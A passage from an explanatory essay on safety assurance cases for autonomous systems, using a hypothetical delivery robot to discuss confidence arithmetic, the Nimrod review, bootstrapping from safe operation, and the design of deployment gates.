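On their account, a case is good enough when its writers have dealt with every doubt they found and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Small doubts may stay if somebody has examined and deliberately accepted them. This is a sensible standard, but it depends on who decides what is credible. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, a collaboration between the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, list the practical handling of defeaters and leftover doubts among the framework's remaining weaknesses,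 along with the lack of a standard way to divide up a large claim without leaving anything out. They propose working through each phase of development and asking the same questions about people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. With this checklist, the delivery company would probably think of rain, but perhaps not of the bus.

### Combining confidence in several claims

The company may be fairly sure of each subclaim but much less sure that they are all true. Suppose the top claim depends on all of the first four subclaims in the table, and the company is 95% confident in each of them and, for simplicity, certain of everything else.

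If the four are independent, so that learning about one tells the company nothing about the others, it can multiply:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

Often nobody knows whether the subclaims are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby give a more cautious rule, which is to add up the doubts. Each of the four subclaims has a 5% chance of being false. At worst, no two are ever false together, so there is a 4 × 5% = 20% chance that one of them is false, and the company can be 80% confident that all four are true. At best, the subclaims are always all true or all false, and the company can be 95% confident. Without knowing how the subclaims depend on one another, the company can only place its confidence somewhere between 80% and 95%.

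The assurance case fails if even one subclaim is false, so it helps when the doubts about the subclaims overlap. If all four doubts come from one question, such as whether the test track resembles the streets, there is only one thing to worry about. Overlap did harm when the planner and the guard shared a camera, because either could prevent a collision by itself, but a camera fault could make both fail.

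Confidence in the top claim falls quickly as a case grows. With twenty subclaims at 95% confidence each, it is about 36% if the subclaims are independent, and the cautious rule guarantees none. To be 95% confident in the top claim however its four subclaims depend on one another, the delivery company would need 98.75% confidence in each. It could also claim less, for example by cutting the robots' speed limit or keeping them off the steeper street. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a team that is 90% confident that part of a system meets one safety level and, with some further modelling, might become 99% confident that it meets the level below.

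There is a serious case against using such numbers. Graydon and Holloway examined twelve proposals for calculating confidence in assurance arguments. As Bloomfield and Rushby report, they made small changes to the proposers' own examples and found that every method could give implausible results. The delivery company's 95% is an engineer's judgement, not a measurement. The company's calculation also includes only the claims that somebody remembered to write down, so the answer would still be 81% if the company had forgotten about buses.

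Bloomfield and Rushby reply that they rely much less on arithmetic than those proposals did. They first check whether the argument is sound, and only then assess how confident to be in it. If every step is deductive and the subclaims are independent, multiplying their probabilities is enough. Where claims depend on one another, they use a probability model for that single step, though they admit that experts can seldom supply all the probabilities such a model needs. They also suggest using deliberately exaggerated figures, such as 95% for high confidence, 5% for low and 1% for a "something missing" placeholder, to see which doubts affect the top claim most.

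This is a good defence of using numbers to decide where to work next. If better braking tests would raise the total more than another thousand simulated journeys, the company should improve the braking tests. It is a much weaker defence of a rule such as "approve anything above 80%". Bloomfield and Rushby offer no evidence that claims held with 81% confidence turn out to be true 81% of the time, and the company that wants the permit also chooses the figures, which gives it an incentive to set them high.

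### Fitting a learned component into the case

The delivery robot uses a neural network to detect people in camera images. Its developers can test the network on thousands of pictures and report a score, but the score does not show whether the robot is safe. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) explains how to connect the score to the robot's safety. SACE, from the University of York, covers a whole autonomous system, and its companion guidance, AMLAS, covers components that use machine learning.

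SACE divides the top claim into two parts, that the system is sufficiently safe inside its operating domain and that it remains sufficiently safe if it ends up outside. For the first part, engineers identify hazardous scenarios and write a safe operating concept, which specifies how the system must handle them. They then turn this concept into safety requirements. At each level of the design, they show with evidence that the design meets a requirement, pass the requirement down to a more detailed level, or do both. They also look for hazards that the design itself has introduced.

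For the delivery robot, the chain might go like this:

1. In one hazardous scenario, a child steps out from behind a parked van.
2. The robot must stop before it reaches her.
3. The perception system must therefore report anyone within four metres, quickly enough for the guard to brake.
4. The neural network must therefore detect at least a stated proportion of children at that distance, in daylight, on these two streets.

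The fourth requirement becomes the top claim of the network's own case. The developers of the network support this claim with evidence about how good their training data is, how they trained the network and how well it performs in varied conditions. If the argument holds, the company can use the claim as a subclaim in the robot's case. The company still has to show that the stated proportion is high enough. The developers can't settle that alone, because it depends on how often children step out and on what the guard does when the network misses one.

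The connection fails if the component and the system describe the world differently. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area. A description of its surroundings that mentions only "people" may omit differences between children and adults that matter for safety. For a delivery robot in an office, the description needs to identify translucent doors, because some sensors cannot detect them. A network's excellent score on pictures of adults would leave the delivery company's case without evidence about children.

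The York diagrams use small black squares to mark where an assurance case needs a further argument for confidence. One is beside the list of hazardous scenarios, because handling every listed scenario perfectly helps little if the list is incomplete. Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can list every scenario on an urban street in detail. They suggest having experienced people with different backgrounds review the scenarios, and comparing the scenarios with what systems encounter in the field.

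SACE also assumes that someone has already produced an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe". The mobility-scooter comparison might not be adequate, because people may tolerate a risk from a person that they would not tolerate from a machine. SACE covers only work done before a system enters service. Chen and colleagues say that producing the evidence AMLAS requires takes a lot of work, much of it manual, and that AMLAS does not fully deal with components that keep learning in use.

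### Keeping the case current

A case describes one version of a system under particular assumptions, and both can change within a week. The company might use another firm's AI model to interpret temporary road signs. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, warn that suppliers may update such models without notice, so a system's owner cannot freeze the version it tested. After such an update, the 200 staged runs would be evidence about a planner that is no longer in use. Lee and colleagues propose treating the case as a shared record with numbered versions, which developers update as they test and monitor the system and regulators and auditors can inspect.

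*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes how the updating could work. During development, engineers label the claims in a GSN diagram. A label can record an assumption that needs monitoring, or the effort needed to renew the evidence. During operation, monitors compare the assumptions with actual conditions, and when an assumption fails, the claim that relies on it reopens. Other monitors keep a confidence score for a claim and reopen the claim when the score drops below a threshold, such as 0.95. After a software update or repeated alerts, engineers sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. They then plan new evidence for the invalid and uncertain claims according to cost and importance for safety.

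For the delivery robot, the claim about the guard would include the dry-pavement braking figure, labelled as an assumption. On the first wet morning, a monitor would detect weaker braking and reopen the claim. Somebody would still have to decide whether the robots should keep running in the meantime, because reopening the claim does not stop them.

Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the development stage. Their example is an illustrative robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store, slows down when radiation passes one threshold and halts when it passes a second. They used one model checker to test whether the robot's control logic followed its rules and another to calculate probabilities. A software tool updates the relevant parts of the assurance case whenever the probability results change, but engineers have to link the first checker's results by hand. The automatic updates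 are useful because existing methods for maintaining safety cases are largely manual, costly and prone to error. But updating the case when a model checker's results change is much easier than updating it when conditions in a city change, and the monitors needed to track those conditions exist only as a design.

Any such system also depends on what engineers did years earlier, as Poti and Stanton argue in *Enabling affordances for AI Governance* (2024). Technical, commercial and market pressures during development, they say, lead to compromises that make an autonomous system harder to maintain and explain. They recommend that organisations manage technical debt (accumulated shortcuts that save time now but make software harder to understand or alter later), check software earlier in development ("shifting left"), and keep records of the work after each stage ends. They argue that these changes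 make it possible to assure a system's results, explain its behaviour and interpret its intent later on, and so to build trustworthiness in steps and layers.

A small shortcut on the delivery robot shows why this is plausible. A programmer with a deadline types the dry-pavement braking figure into both the planner and the guard without noting where it came from. Two years later, another programmer corrects only one copy. After a collision, nobody can explain why the robot braked late or say which tests relied on the old figure. If the first programmer had stored the figure once, alongside the test that produced it, answering both questions would take a few minutes.

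Poti and Stanton did not field-test their conceptual model, so it is unclear how much their proposed changes would improve an assurance case or what the changes would cost. Earlier checks help only if they can reveal the fault. The satellite team that Hobbs and colleagues describe ran thousands of simulations before anyone found the error in its waypoint calculation.

### Extending the method to ethical claims

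The trial could be unfair even if the delivery robots are safe. Residents who never order anything would have to share their pavement with the robots, and a blind resident might have to change her route. Porter and colleagues have designed a template called PRAISE for arguing about such matters. Its top claim is that using a particular system in a particular setting would be ethically acceptable, meaning that nobody it affects could reasonably object.

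Four principles from medical ethics provide the main subclaims. The system should benefit the people it affects, cause them no unjustified harm, and respect their ability to live by their own reasons. The fourth principle, justice, requires comparing the results of the other three across groups to see who benefits, who bears the remaining risk and whose choices are reduced. Transparency supports these subclaims and applies to the assurance process as well as the machine.

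An ordinary safety case would fit under the second principle. PRAISE would also give the company a place to address compensation, which the safety table omits because paying an injured visitor does not make a robot safer. Compensation might matter a great deal to whether residents could reasonably object to the trial.

Porter and colleagues supply the structure of the argument but want the people affected to help fill it in and, if necessary, change it. They intend it as an aid to human judgement and warn against working through it mechanically. Their example is a hypothetical robotaxi service, so the argument hasn't been tested in a real dispute, where much will depend on how people interpret "reasonably". If the blind resident objects and the company offers her a phone app that shows where the robots are, both sides can record their reasons in the template, but it doesn't determine whether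 the app is a good enough answer.

### When a case becomes paperwork

On 2 September 2006, leaking fuel reached a hot pipe on an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft over Afghanistan. The aircraft caught fire and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

Charles Haddon-Cave, who led *The Nimrod Review* (2009), called that safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". In a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, he blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The delivery company could easily make the same mistake with its 50,000 kilometres.

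*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes how the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft went wrong. The aircraft's original manufacturers wrote it without the RAF engineers and aircrew at the Nimrod's home base, very few of whom knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session. About 40% of the risks had been neither closed nor properly mitigated, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The case did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in a compartment where fuel lines ran close to very hot pipes.

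He found similar faults in other military safety cases. Their writers gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and auditors checked that people had followed the procedure without asking whether the argument was sound. The most serious fault for the method was that the writers set out to show that an aircraft was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe. He thinks that GSN can encourage this, because the diagram starts with the desired conclusion at the top. He also mentions diagrams several yards long and warns that people find false comfort in complexity. An inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already heard similar complaints about safety cases on the railways.

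These examples come from investigations of disasters, so they cannot show how often safety cases go wrong. Haddon-Cave himself calls safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. But the Nimrod disaster shows that a bad safety case can do harm by reassuring people who might otherwise have inspected the pipes.

His main remedy was to have the armed services write their own cases, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He wanted the documents to be short and easy to understand, and to be called "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. Two safety specialists at York, John McDermid and Tim Kelly, similarly advised writers to argue that "the risks are controlled" and to say where work remains. Kelly added that a case needs people who are good at challenging arguments as well as people good at building them.

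The government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014), but rejected the new name. The authority, an independent regulator set up after the review, now devotes a chapter of its manual on air system safety cases to the pitfalls. The Office for Nuclear Regulation lists the Nimrod shortcomings in its guidance for inspectors.

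Writing the assurance case in-house addresses ignorance better than bias. The delivery company's technicians know which robot pulls to the left, and its supervisor knows which alarms she has learned to ignore, so both should help write the case. But they work for a company that wants to expand, which could bias them. A countercase from a separate team would help counter that bias, but only if someone has to act on it. When 40% of the Nimrod's risks were still open, an official who refused to sign would have been more useful than a clearer diagram.

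## How safe operation justifies a larger next step

A safe record is evidence of safety, even though the Nimrod's 30 years of flying did not prove it safe. Statisticians can calculate roughly how much future operation such a record supports.

### Why driving alone cannot establish a very low accident rate

Suppose a car causes a death with probability p in any one mile, and what happens in one mile does not affect the next. The probability that it drives n miles without a death is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−pn) when p is small. A dangerous car can pass a test by luck, so testers choose a distance long enough to make such luck unlikely. If they want confidence C, a car exactly at the permitted limit should have a probability of only 1 − C of passing:

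e^(−pn) = 1 − C, and therefore n = −ln(1 − C) ÷ p

For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the test has to be about three times as long as the average distance between deaths at the limit.

American drivers are the usual yardstick. Autonomous Vehicle International gives their record as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing with 95% confidence that a self-driving car does no worse takes

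2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. Kalra and Paddock, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, published this figure in 2016. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years, according to Strigini (2021), in *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*. The yardstick may also be too lenient. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* points out that the average includes drunk drivers, 20-year-old cars and dangerous weather, while a new robotaxi may drive slowly on good roads. If the fair limit were half as high, the test would be twice as long.

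The 95% means that a system worse than the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing, as Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. The probability that a system that has passed is safe is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how good the system was likely to be before the test.

By the same formula, the delivery company can divide 3 by its 50,000 kilometres and have 95% confidence that, on the campus, its robots injure someone less than once in about 17,000 kilometres.

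Aviation has an even harder target, which Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) give in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* as at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the formula, demonstrating this would take about three billion failure-free hours. Western aviation regulators require software developers to follow demanding practices instead of asking for such a demonstration. The UK's nuclear regulator asks for evidence of good development and independent checks, including statistical testing, but usually for systems with less extreme targets.

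Engineers know something about a car before it drives a mile, from its design and from simulations. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with test results. It normally requires a complete probability distribution for the car's accident rate, which nobody can really supply, and Strigini complains that engineers "are asked to pretend they know more than they do". He and his colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference instead. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence justifies, such as "90% sure that the rate is below this figure", and calculates the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with them.

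This reduces the distance only if the assessor is already confident enough that the car is safe. Bishop and colleagues report that 69 million miles are enough if the assessor is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than the limit. Hardly anyone could justify such a belief about a new car, and Strigini notes that with only 10% prior confidence, the conservative method needs more miles than Kalra and Paddock's.

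### Predicting only the next period

The 275 million miles are needed to support a claim about the car's accident rate for as long as it is in use. A regulator deciding whether to allow six months of operation can instead ask how likely it is that nothing will go wrong in those six months, which is easier to answer.

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, think airliner certification already works this way. The rules require that no catastrophic failure be expected in the lifetime of all aircraft of one type, which might be a billion flights. There might be a thousand test flights before certification. They cannot support a prediction about a billion flights, but together with confidence in how the software was developed, they may support a prediction about the first six months, when only a few aircraft are flying. If those months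 pass without a failure, certifiers have much more experience to use in judging the next six months, when the fleet will be larger.

Engineers call this bootstrapping. Rushby and colleagues offered it as a theory of what certifiers do, and proposed to test it by asking certifiers whether they found it plausible and what numbers they would use in it.

### A worked case

Suppose the delivery company has spent a year checking its software and is 90% sure that it contains no fault that could injure anyone. This prior probability is θ = 0.9. Few people would be that confident in a pavement robot, but the figure keeps the arithmetic simple. The robots have made r = 1,000 deliveries without an injury, and the city wants to know how likely they are to make another n without one.

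If the software is fault-free, it will survive any number of runs. If it is faulty, it survives each run with some unknown probability x. Before any deliveries, the probability of surviving the first r was therefore θ + (1 − θ)xʳ, and the probability of surviving r + n was the same expression with r + n in place of r. Dividing the second by the first gives the probability of surviving the next n, now that the first r have gone well:

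[θ + (1 − θ)x^(r+n)] ÷ [θ + (1 − θ)xʳ]

Because x is unknown, the conservative method uses the value of x that gives the lowest answer. A mixture of several values could not give a lower answer, because its result is a weighted average of their separate answers, and an average cannot be below the lowest of the numbers averaged.

Take n = 1,000 and write y for x¹⁰⁰⁰, the chance that faulty software survives a thousand runs. After multiplying top and bottom by ten, the fraction is

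(9 + y²) ÷ (9 + y)

It is lowest where its slope is zero, which happens when y² + 18y − 9 = 0. This gives y = √90 − 9 ≈ 0.487, and substituting that value back gives 0.974. So the company can be at least 97.4% confident that the next thousand runs will go well. The worst case for this prediction is software that fails about once in 1,400 runs. Much less reliable software would probably have failed already, and much more reliable software would probably survive the next thousand runs too.

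For n = 10,000 the fraction becomes (9 + y¹¹) ÷ (9 + y), and its lowest value, found numerically, is 0.927, at y ≈ 0.781. In this worst case, the software fails about once in 4,000 runs. It had a 78% chance of completing the first thousand runs without failure but has only an 8% chance of completing the next ten thousand.

| Runs ahead, after 1,000 without failure | Lowest probability of no failure | Highest chance of a failure |
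|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 97.4% | 2.6% |
| 5,000 | 94.0% | 6.0% |
| 10,000 | 92.7% | 7.3% |
| 100,000 | 90.5% | 9.5% |

The chance that the next step goes well depends on its size compared with the experience so far. After 10,000 clean runs, another 10,000 would again be at least 97.4% likely to go well. For very large steps, the figure falls towards 90%, the company's confidence before the first delivery, so the clean runs have added almost nothing.

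The company could therefore ask to double its experience each time instead of multiplying it by eleven at once. This does not make the software safer. If the robots make the same 10,000 runs under the same conditions, the chance of at least one failure is the same whether the city grants permission once or four times. Smaller steps help if people use the pauses to look for problems and stop when they find them. They also limit how many robots are on the streets when a fault first appears. Software that fails once in 4,000 runs would cause two or three failures in 10,000 runs if nobody stopped the fleet. With 200 robots out on the first icy morning, several failures could happen before anyone understood the first.

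### How fast a fleet can grow

Bishop and colleagues use this reasoning to plan a fleet. Their "confidence horizon" is the amount of future operation that a mishap-free record supports at a chosen level of confidence. It equals the operation so far multiplied by k, which depends on the prior confidence that the system is fault-free. With 92% prior confidence and a required 95% chance of no mishap, k is 5. In Strigini's slides, one vehicle that runs for a year without a mishap justifies five more vehicle-years. If those also pass without a mishap, the total of six vehicle-years justifies another thirty.

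Small steps need little prior confidence that a system is fault-free. To have a 95% chance of no mishap in a step as large as all previous operation, a decision-maker must start with 82% confidence. For a step one-fifth as large, 50% is enough. A step a hundred times as large needs about 95%, roughly the same as the target chance of no mishap.

A growing fleet uses up its horizon sooner than a fleet of constant size. Bishop and colleagues describe a hypothetical fleet in a simple, protected setting such as a mine. Five vehicles run for two years without a mishap. With k = 5, those 120 vehicle-months support another 600, enough for the same five vehicles to run for ten years. But if a factory then adds ten vehicles a month, the fleet will use up the 600 vehicle-months in about ten months. If the factory instead adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the horizon never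 drops below 15.4 months, which gives the people in charge more time to react.

If a fleet starts from almost nothing and grows at a constant rate, its total operation increases with the square of time, so multiplying the total by k + 1 takes √(k + 1) times as long. With k = 5, a clean first year supports about 1.45 more years of operation, regardless of how many vehicles the factory makes each month.

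For cars on public roads, Bishop and colleagues do not expect anyone to have much confidence that the software is free of dangerous faults, so they use an approximation for the first months. Suppose the evidence makes a decision-maker 80% sure that a car causes no more than one accident in 100 million kilometres. Over the first million kilometres, such a car has at most about a 1% chance of an accident, so treating it as fault-free makes little difference. If the decision-maker requires a 90% chance of no accident, k is 3, which means the next step can include up to three times as much driving as the fleet has already completed without an accident. One test car can run in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. The fleet then has 13 accident-free vehicle-months, enough to justify running nine cars for another 4.3 months.

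Bishop and colleagues assume that a single accident removes all confidence in the car, an approximation that gets worse as the distance grows. A car that meets the limit of one accident in 100 million kilometres has about a 10% chance of an accident in its first 10 million, and about a 50% chance by 70 million. The assumption is reasonable early on, because a car as safe as claimed should hardly ever have an accident so soon. Later, an accident could mean that the car is bad or that an acceptable car has been unlucky, and Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet distinguish the two.

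How much safe operation it takes to restore confidence after a failure depends partly on what the records contain. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that can fail by intervening when it should not or by letting something dangerous through. In one calculation, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. Restoring 95% confidence then takes roughly ten billion more correct decisions if the log does not show which kind of mistake it was, and about ten trillion if it does.

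Surprisingly, recording the type of mistake can make it harder to restore confidence in a monitor. A sceptic can then suppose that a good monitor would almost never make that type of mistake, so one example counts heavily against the monitor. Lumping the types together hides this possibility. In a version of the calculation with weaker assumptions about the monitor, no number of further successes is enough to restore confidence. A worst-case method is therefore conservative only relative to the information people put into it, so a company with vague logs can look safer than it should.

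### Koopman's objection

Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, who commented on a draft of Bishop and colleagues' paper, thinks bootstrapping of this kind is unsafe on public roads. *SCSC Talk* (2022), the announcement of a lecture he gave that December, says that arguing from test mileage alone exposes road users to undue risk. *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), an outline of the lecture, rejects bootstrapping by miles, phased deployment, and arguments that the system is "probably perfect". The θ in the worked case is a "probably perfect" argument. Koopman concludes that "safety testing" without a driver in the car is unsafe, and that bootstrapping does not fix this.

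The mathematics supports his point about mileage alone. If the company has no prior evidence that its software is fault-free, θ is zero and the formula reduces to xⁿ, which can be arbitrarily close to zero under pessimistic assumptions. A thousand clean runs then guarantee nothing about the next thousand. The result in the worked case depends on the 90% figure, which the company supplied. If the evidence justified only 60%, the highest chance of a failure in the next thousand runs would be 12.7% instead of 2.6%.

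Small risks can also add up to a large one. Suppose a decision-maker is only 50% sure that the software is fault-free and allows steps one-fifth as large as all previous operation. Each step has at most a 5% chance of a mishap. After 26 steps, total operation has grown more than a hundredfold, and the chance of at least one mishap can be nearly 50%, even though the city approved each step on a correct calculation.

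Clean runs alone also cannot raise the guaranteed value of θ. However many runs go well, the software might still have a fault so rare that it probably would not have appeared in any of them. To become more confident that no fault exists, the company needs another kind of evidence, such as a proof or an analysis of a near miss. Bishop and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for cars and expect manufacturers to continue simulations and other checks alongside operation.

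Supporters of bootstrapping reply that someone has to decide with incomplete evidence anyway, and that a city can question or refuse an explicit limit of 2.6% more easily than an assurance that the company is "proceeding cautiously". They also argue that waiting does harm. Strigini cites an estimate by Kalra and Groves of RAND that introducing cars 10% safer than human drivers soon would save more lives over 30 years than waiting for cars that are 90% safer. But this argument holds only if the first cars really are 10% safer, which nobody can show when the decision is due. Strigini adds that the public may dislike having risk transferred to people who cannot control it.

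Koopman proposes bootstrapping on the safety case instead of on vehicle testing. His earlier paper with Wagner, *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), suggests what this could involve. Koopman and Wagner accept that companies will probably have to decide whether to deploy before they have enough accident data. They would base the first decision on a practicable amount of testing, rigorous engineering and a strong safety culture, and then require stringent monitoring through safety performance indicators, which measure whether the system is as safe as expected.

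For the delivery robots, this could mean that the city allows expansion only while the claims in the company's assurance case remain true. If a robot needs more room to stop on a wet morning than the guard allows, the expansion stops, even if nobody was in the way. If the city judged safety only by the number of runs without injuries, it would count that run as a success.

The advantage is that a company can learn from a long stop without anyone getting hurt. But this doesn't remove all the risk, because the robots are still on the pavement while the company collects the measurements, and a fault that nobody thought to measure will show up first as an accident. A flawed safety case, such as the Nimrod's, would also be a poor basis for bootstrapping.

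The two approaches can be combined. Bishop and colleagues let the user decide what counts as a mishap, and for safety they prefer to include events that could have caused an accident. The company could count every stop that exceeds the guard's allowance and run the same calculation. Because a robot is less likely to be free of close calls than free of injuries, the company would have to start with a lower θ and take smaller steps. But under this calculation, the city should stop at the first close call instead of the first injury. On the available arguments, Koopman is right that mileage should not justify expansion by itself, but the calculation is still useful for deciding how large a step the other evidence justifies.

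### When the software or the surroundings change

All the calculations so far assume that the next thousand runs will be like the last thousand. This assumption is weakest when the software changes, and Koopman's objection includes phased releases of software updates. If the delivery company changes its route planner every month, it has to decide each time whether its thousand clean runs still count as evidence that the system is safe.

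Discarding the old runs seems wasteful. With r back at zero, the company can promise no more than the 90% it started with, even if the update only corrected a spelling mistake on the supervisor's screen. Counting them in full is risky, because retraining a neural network to remove one fault can introduce another. Bishop and colleagues warn that repairs might just make the failure rate go up and down without improving it. They say old runs can count in full if the company convincingly shows that the change has not made the system less safe, in which case any error is on the pessimistic side. But a change that reduces mistakes overall can still make a system more dangerous, as the earlier case of the improved controller and its guard showed.

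People are usually fairly sure, but not certain, that a change is harmless. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (August 2026), Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao calculate how much old evidence is worth in such cases. Their example is an unchanged car that has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer. Difficult conditions make up 14% of the situations it meets in winter and 9% in summer, and they use this difference to justify 90% confidence that the car is no more likely to fail in summer. The assessor is also 80% sure beforehand that the car fails in at most one in 10,000 situations in either season, and wants to show that it fails in at most one in 1,000 in summer.

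After 200 summer situations without a failure, the assessor can be at least 84.4% confident of this. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter situations raises the figure to about 89.9%. About 120 more failure-free summer situations would have the same effect, so each winter situation counts for roughly an eighth of a summer one. The benefit levels off because more winter driving cannot show whether summer really is no worse. These numbers are illustrative, not measurements from a real car, and the ratio would differ with other starting beliefs. Still, the calculation offers a sensible way to give old evidence partial weight instead of counting it in full or discarding it.

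Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. Salako and Muhammad say their results apply only between significant updates or changes in the surroundings, unless somebody extends the method. A developer that retrains its system every few weeks may therefore never build up a long record to which the simple calculations apply. Updating less often would allow longer records, but it might also keep vehicles with known faults on the road for longer.

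The delivery company also faces the problem that it is moving to harder conditions. The winter evidence was useful because summer was probably easier, but streets are harder than a campus. Nobody could claim with 90% confidence that the robots will be no more likely to fail on the streets, so the 50,000 kilometres are worth much less than an eighth of their length as evidence. Strigini mentions a better strategy of deliberately testing in demanding conditions and then deploying in milder ones. The company could build a course on its campus with more roadworks, wet kerbs and unpredictable volunteers than the two quiet streets have. Runs without failures on that course would be some evidence that the robots are safe on the streets.

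### When more successes lower confidence

The formulas also assume that runs are independent, but real runs tend to resemble others made around the same time. If a robot makes forty deliveries on one dry day, the fortieth provides less evidence of its safety than the first.

Salako and Zhao examine what happens when an assessor has even a small doubt that runs are independent. Their model allows failures to cluster. In the extreme case, every later run has the same result as the first. A system with a failure rate of one in 10,000 then has a 99.99% chance of passing a test of any length, and ten million successes are no better evidence than one.

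In the examples, the target is a failure rate of at most one in 10,000, a figure from the assessment of a safety system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station. The assessor gives such clustering a 5% probability. As successes accumulate, the lowest confidence the assessor can justify rises to a peak, then falls towards zero.

A simplified version for the delivery robots shows why. Suppose the company wants to show that they fail at most once in 10,000 runs, and the assessor begins with three possibilities in mind:

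- There is an 80% chance that the robots are good and fail once in 20,000 runs, at random.
- There is a 15% chance that they are bad and fail once in 1,000 runs, at random.
- There is a 5% chance that they fail once in 1,000 runs on average, but only in long bad spells, so they have a 99.9% chance of getting through the whole test however long it is.

After 5,000 clean runs, the assessor can almost rule out robots that fail at random once in 1,000 runs, and confidence in the target has risen from 80% to 92%. But even good robots fail about once in 20,000 runs, so they have only a 37% chance of completing 20,000 runs without a failure and less than a 1% chance of completing 100,000. Robots with bad spells are as likely as before to pass either test. Confidence therefore drops to 85% after 20,000 clean runs and to about 10% after 100,000, when the most likely explanation is that the test never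 reached the conditions in which the robots fail.

An assessor who also thought the robots might be completely fault-free would have another explanation for a long run of successes. Salako and Zhao report preliminary results in which allowing for this possibility brings the cautious and ordinary calculations much closer together, even after very many successes. The worked case avoided the problem partly because it allowed for fault-free software, although its faulty software also failed at random. Salako and Muhammad find the same rise and fall with a more detailed model of a car's safety monitor. The cautious calculation stays close to the ordinary one for longer when the assessor has less doubt about independence.

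The fall in confidence is a reason for a company to find out why nothing has gone wrong, not to stop testing before it looks too successful. Salako and Zhao suggest that the tests may have been too easy or that the method of detecting failures may be missing them. The delivery company can check its detection by having a robot bump into a padded dummy and seeing whether the incident appears in the log. To check whether the tests were too easy, it needs runs that differ from those it already has. Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer operation to predict winter, and note that one test vehicle cannot sample every region where a fleet will later work. The city could learn more from a hundred deliveries in sleet than from another ten thousand on dry afternoons.

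## Deciding when a system gets more freedom or less

Deliveries in sleet would give the city better evidence, but someone still has to use that evidence to decide what the system may do and under what conditions. This decision happens at a gate, which has six parts: the freedom requested, the evidence required, the person who decides, the limits on the new freedom, the monitoring afterwards, and the events that send the system back to an earlier stage.

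### One gate for the delivery robots

Suppose the month's trial has gone well. Three robots each made about twenty deliveries a day, 1,800 in all, and injured nobody. The company now asks to run six robots on four streets, in daylight and after dark. The city agrees to part of this and writes a permit.

| Part of the gate | What the permit specifies |
|---|---|
| Freedom | Six robots instead of three, on four streets instead of two, for one month and only in daylight |
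| Evidence | The full log of the trial, staged runs on wet kerbs, supervisor drills that last a whole shift, and a new check of the assurance case against the two extra streets |
| Who decides | The city's head of road safety, advised by an engineer whom the city chooses and the company pays |
| Limits | Six kilometres an hour, no more than three robots per supervisor, and no software update without the city's agreement |
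| Monitoring | Every stopping distance, every halt on a crossing, every time a supervisor steps in, and complaints that residents send directly to the city |
| Return to an earlier stage | Any injury, or any stop longer than the guard allows, takes all six robots off the streets. Five halts on crossings in the month take the fleet back to three robots on two streets |

The city refused night work because the whole trial took place in daylight. The refusal also keeps the lighting from changing at the same time as the streets and the size of the fleet, so if robots begin halting on crossings, the cause will be easier to find.

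The evidence should come from the work the system will do. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of AI agents in digital and physical settings, describes a study in which agents operated an atomic-force microscope. Agents that answered questions about the subject well did not reliably do the laboratory work well. The city should also set the list of evidence before the trial starts, because a company that chooses the evidence afterwards can leave out whatever went badly.

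*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI-controlled robots, recommends specifying five things for each monitored condition: an assumption, a signal, a threshold, a response and an authority. For braking, the assumption is that a robot can stop within 2.5 metres, the signal is its measured stopping distance, and the threshold is any stop longer than 2.5 metres. The response is to clear the streets of robots within, say, ten minutes, and the authority is a named engineer who confirms that the problem is over. The survey also recommends watching for gradual changes, such as more frequent replanning or human intervention, because a safety margin can shrink for weeks before anything fails.

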